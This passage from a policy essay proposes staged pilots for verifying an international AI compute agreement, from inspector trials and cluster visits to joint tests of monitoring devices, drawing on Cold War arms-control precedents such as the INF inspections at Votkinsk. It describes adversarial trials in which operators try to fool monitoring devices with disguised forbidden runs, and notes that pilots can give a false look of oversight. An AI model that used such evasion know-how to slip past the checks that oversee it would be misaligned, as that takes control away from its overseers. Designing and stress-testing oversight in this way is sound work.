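Eleven successes in 11 varied trials would therefore be fairly good evidence that the method meets the standard. Showing that honest operators trigger false alarms in fewer than 5% of visits would take 59 visits without a false alarm, so most of those trials would have to use single halls or groups of racks. The next stage would be justified if the inspectors passed both tests and the companies could accept what the inspectors had learned. Passing would not prove that the method works against a determined government, which may be better at cheating than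 a domestic team.

### Visiting an unimportant cluster

Next, each side would let the other visit one cluster with few secrets, such as a university machine with older chips and no military users. Private scientists did something similar in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, worked with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up American earthquake sensors near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan.

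The visits would test notices, visas, interpreters, escorts and the format of the logs. They would need their own technical talks beforehand, and the hundred questions that Lajoie and Medvedev settled suggest how many small things can go wrong. This stage would succeed if both teams signed reports with the same chip counts, resolved any discrepancies by the agreed deadline and found no planted devices. Success would provide almost no evidence about whether either country had a secret cluster.

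### Testing equipment together

The third stage would put monitoring devices on the same cluster. In August and September 1988, American and Soviet teams each used their own instruments to measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Two years later, a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests entered into force, with new verification rules that drew on the experiment.

The current sensors, the exact reruns and the network gateway are candidates for a joint trial. Evaluators are also working on tests that protect both parties' secrets. According to MINT Research, staff at Google DeepMind described one in which Google could not see the evaluator's questions.

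Each side should spend several months trying to fool the other's devices and extract secrets through them. The operators would run a secret mix of permitted and forbidden jobs, and the two governments would compare the devices' readings with the record of what ran only afterwards. A device should advance if it catches an agreed share of disguised runs, keeps false alarms manageable across 100,000 chips and reveals nothing beyond its permitted output. Until then, it should stay out of the treaty. The two sides should also write the devices' operating procedures during the trial, since disagreement about procedures helped delay CargoScan.

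### Making the visits binding

Binding visits could start at a few large training clusters with the checks that already work, such as counting chips and inspecting seals. Log checks and monitoring devices would follow as they passed their trials. Covering more sites would be justified after the first year if neither side had refused a visit, every discrepancy had been explained or was under review by the commission, and companies had found no serious leaks.

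Judging by 1988, the government teams could probably be ready within a year. But if the devices took as long as CargoScan, the full system would take more than two years from the time the two sides agreed to it. Waiting for every device would give a reluctant government an easy excuse for delay. The INF agency worked quickly because it had a legal deadline, so an AI agreement should set dates for the basic visits even if it sets none for the equipment trials.

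### Do pilots build trust or false confidence?

Supporters of starting small can cite the years before the INF Treaty. The Stockholm Document, a 1986 agreement among 35 countries, let small teams inspect large military exercises. According to Harahan, only five such inspections took place in 1987, and the United States conducted one of them. In 1988, American and Soviet teams were inspecting each other's missile bases. The earlier inspections made the idea of foreign inspectors less strange, though they didn't cause the INF Treaty.

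Working together also changed some of the people involved. A US defense contractor told The Moscow Times that a generation of officers and industry staff on both sides had grown up together and learned to understand each other. At least half a dozen marriages resulted from the work at Votkinsk. A counterintelligence officer might see those marriages as a security risk, and they raise the same question about independence as METR's friendships with Anthropic staff.

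Critics worry that a pilot can look like oversight without providing any. Gyges finds the suggestion that METR could check Anthropic so implausible that it resembles an attempt to evade oversight. A government could use an exemplary visit to a harmless cluster to evade oversight too, by arguing that it had proved its openness and needed to do nothing more. Success at the easiest site might also persuade politicians to accept a limit that inspectors can't enforce at the hardest ones.

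The critics are right that a friendly pilot proves little. Good relations between inspectors did not save the INF Treaty, and by 2012 George Connell, one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk, already saw little hope of further cooperation with Moscow. But trials in which one team really tries to cheat can show that a method fails before anyone relies on it. The governments would have to set the pass marks in advance and share the failures with each other, including those that embarrass the host or the equipment makers.
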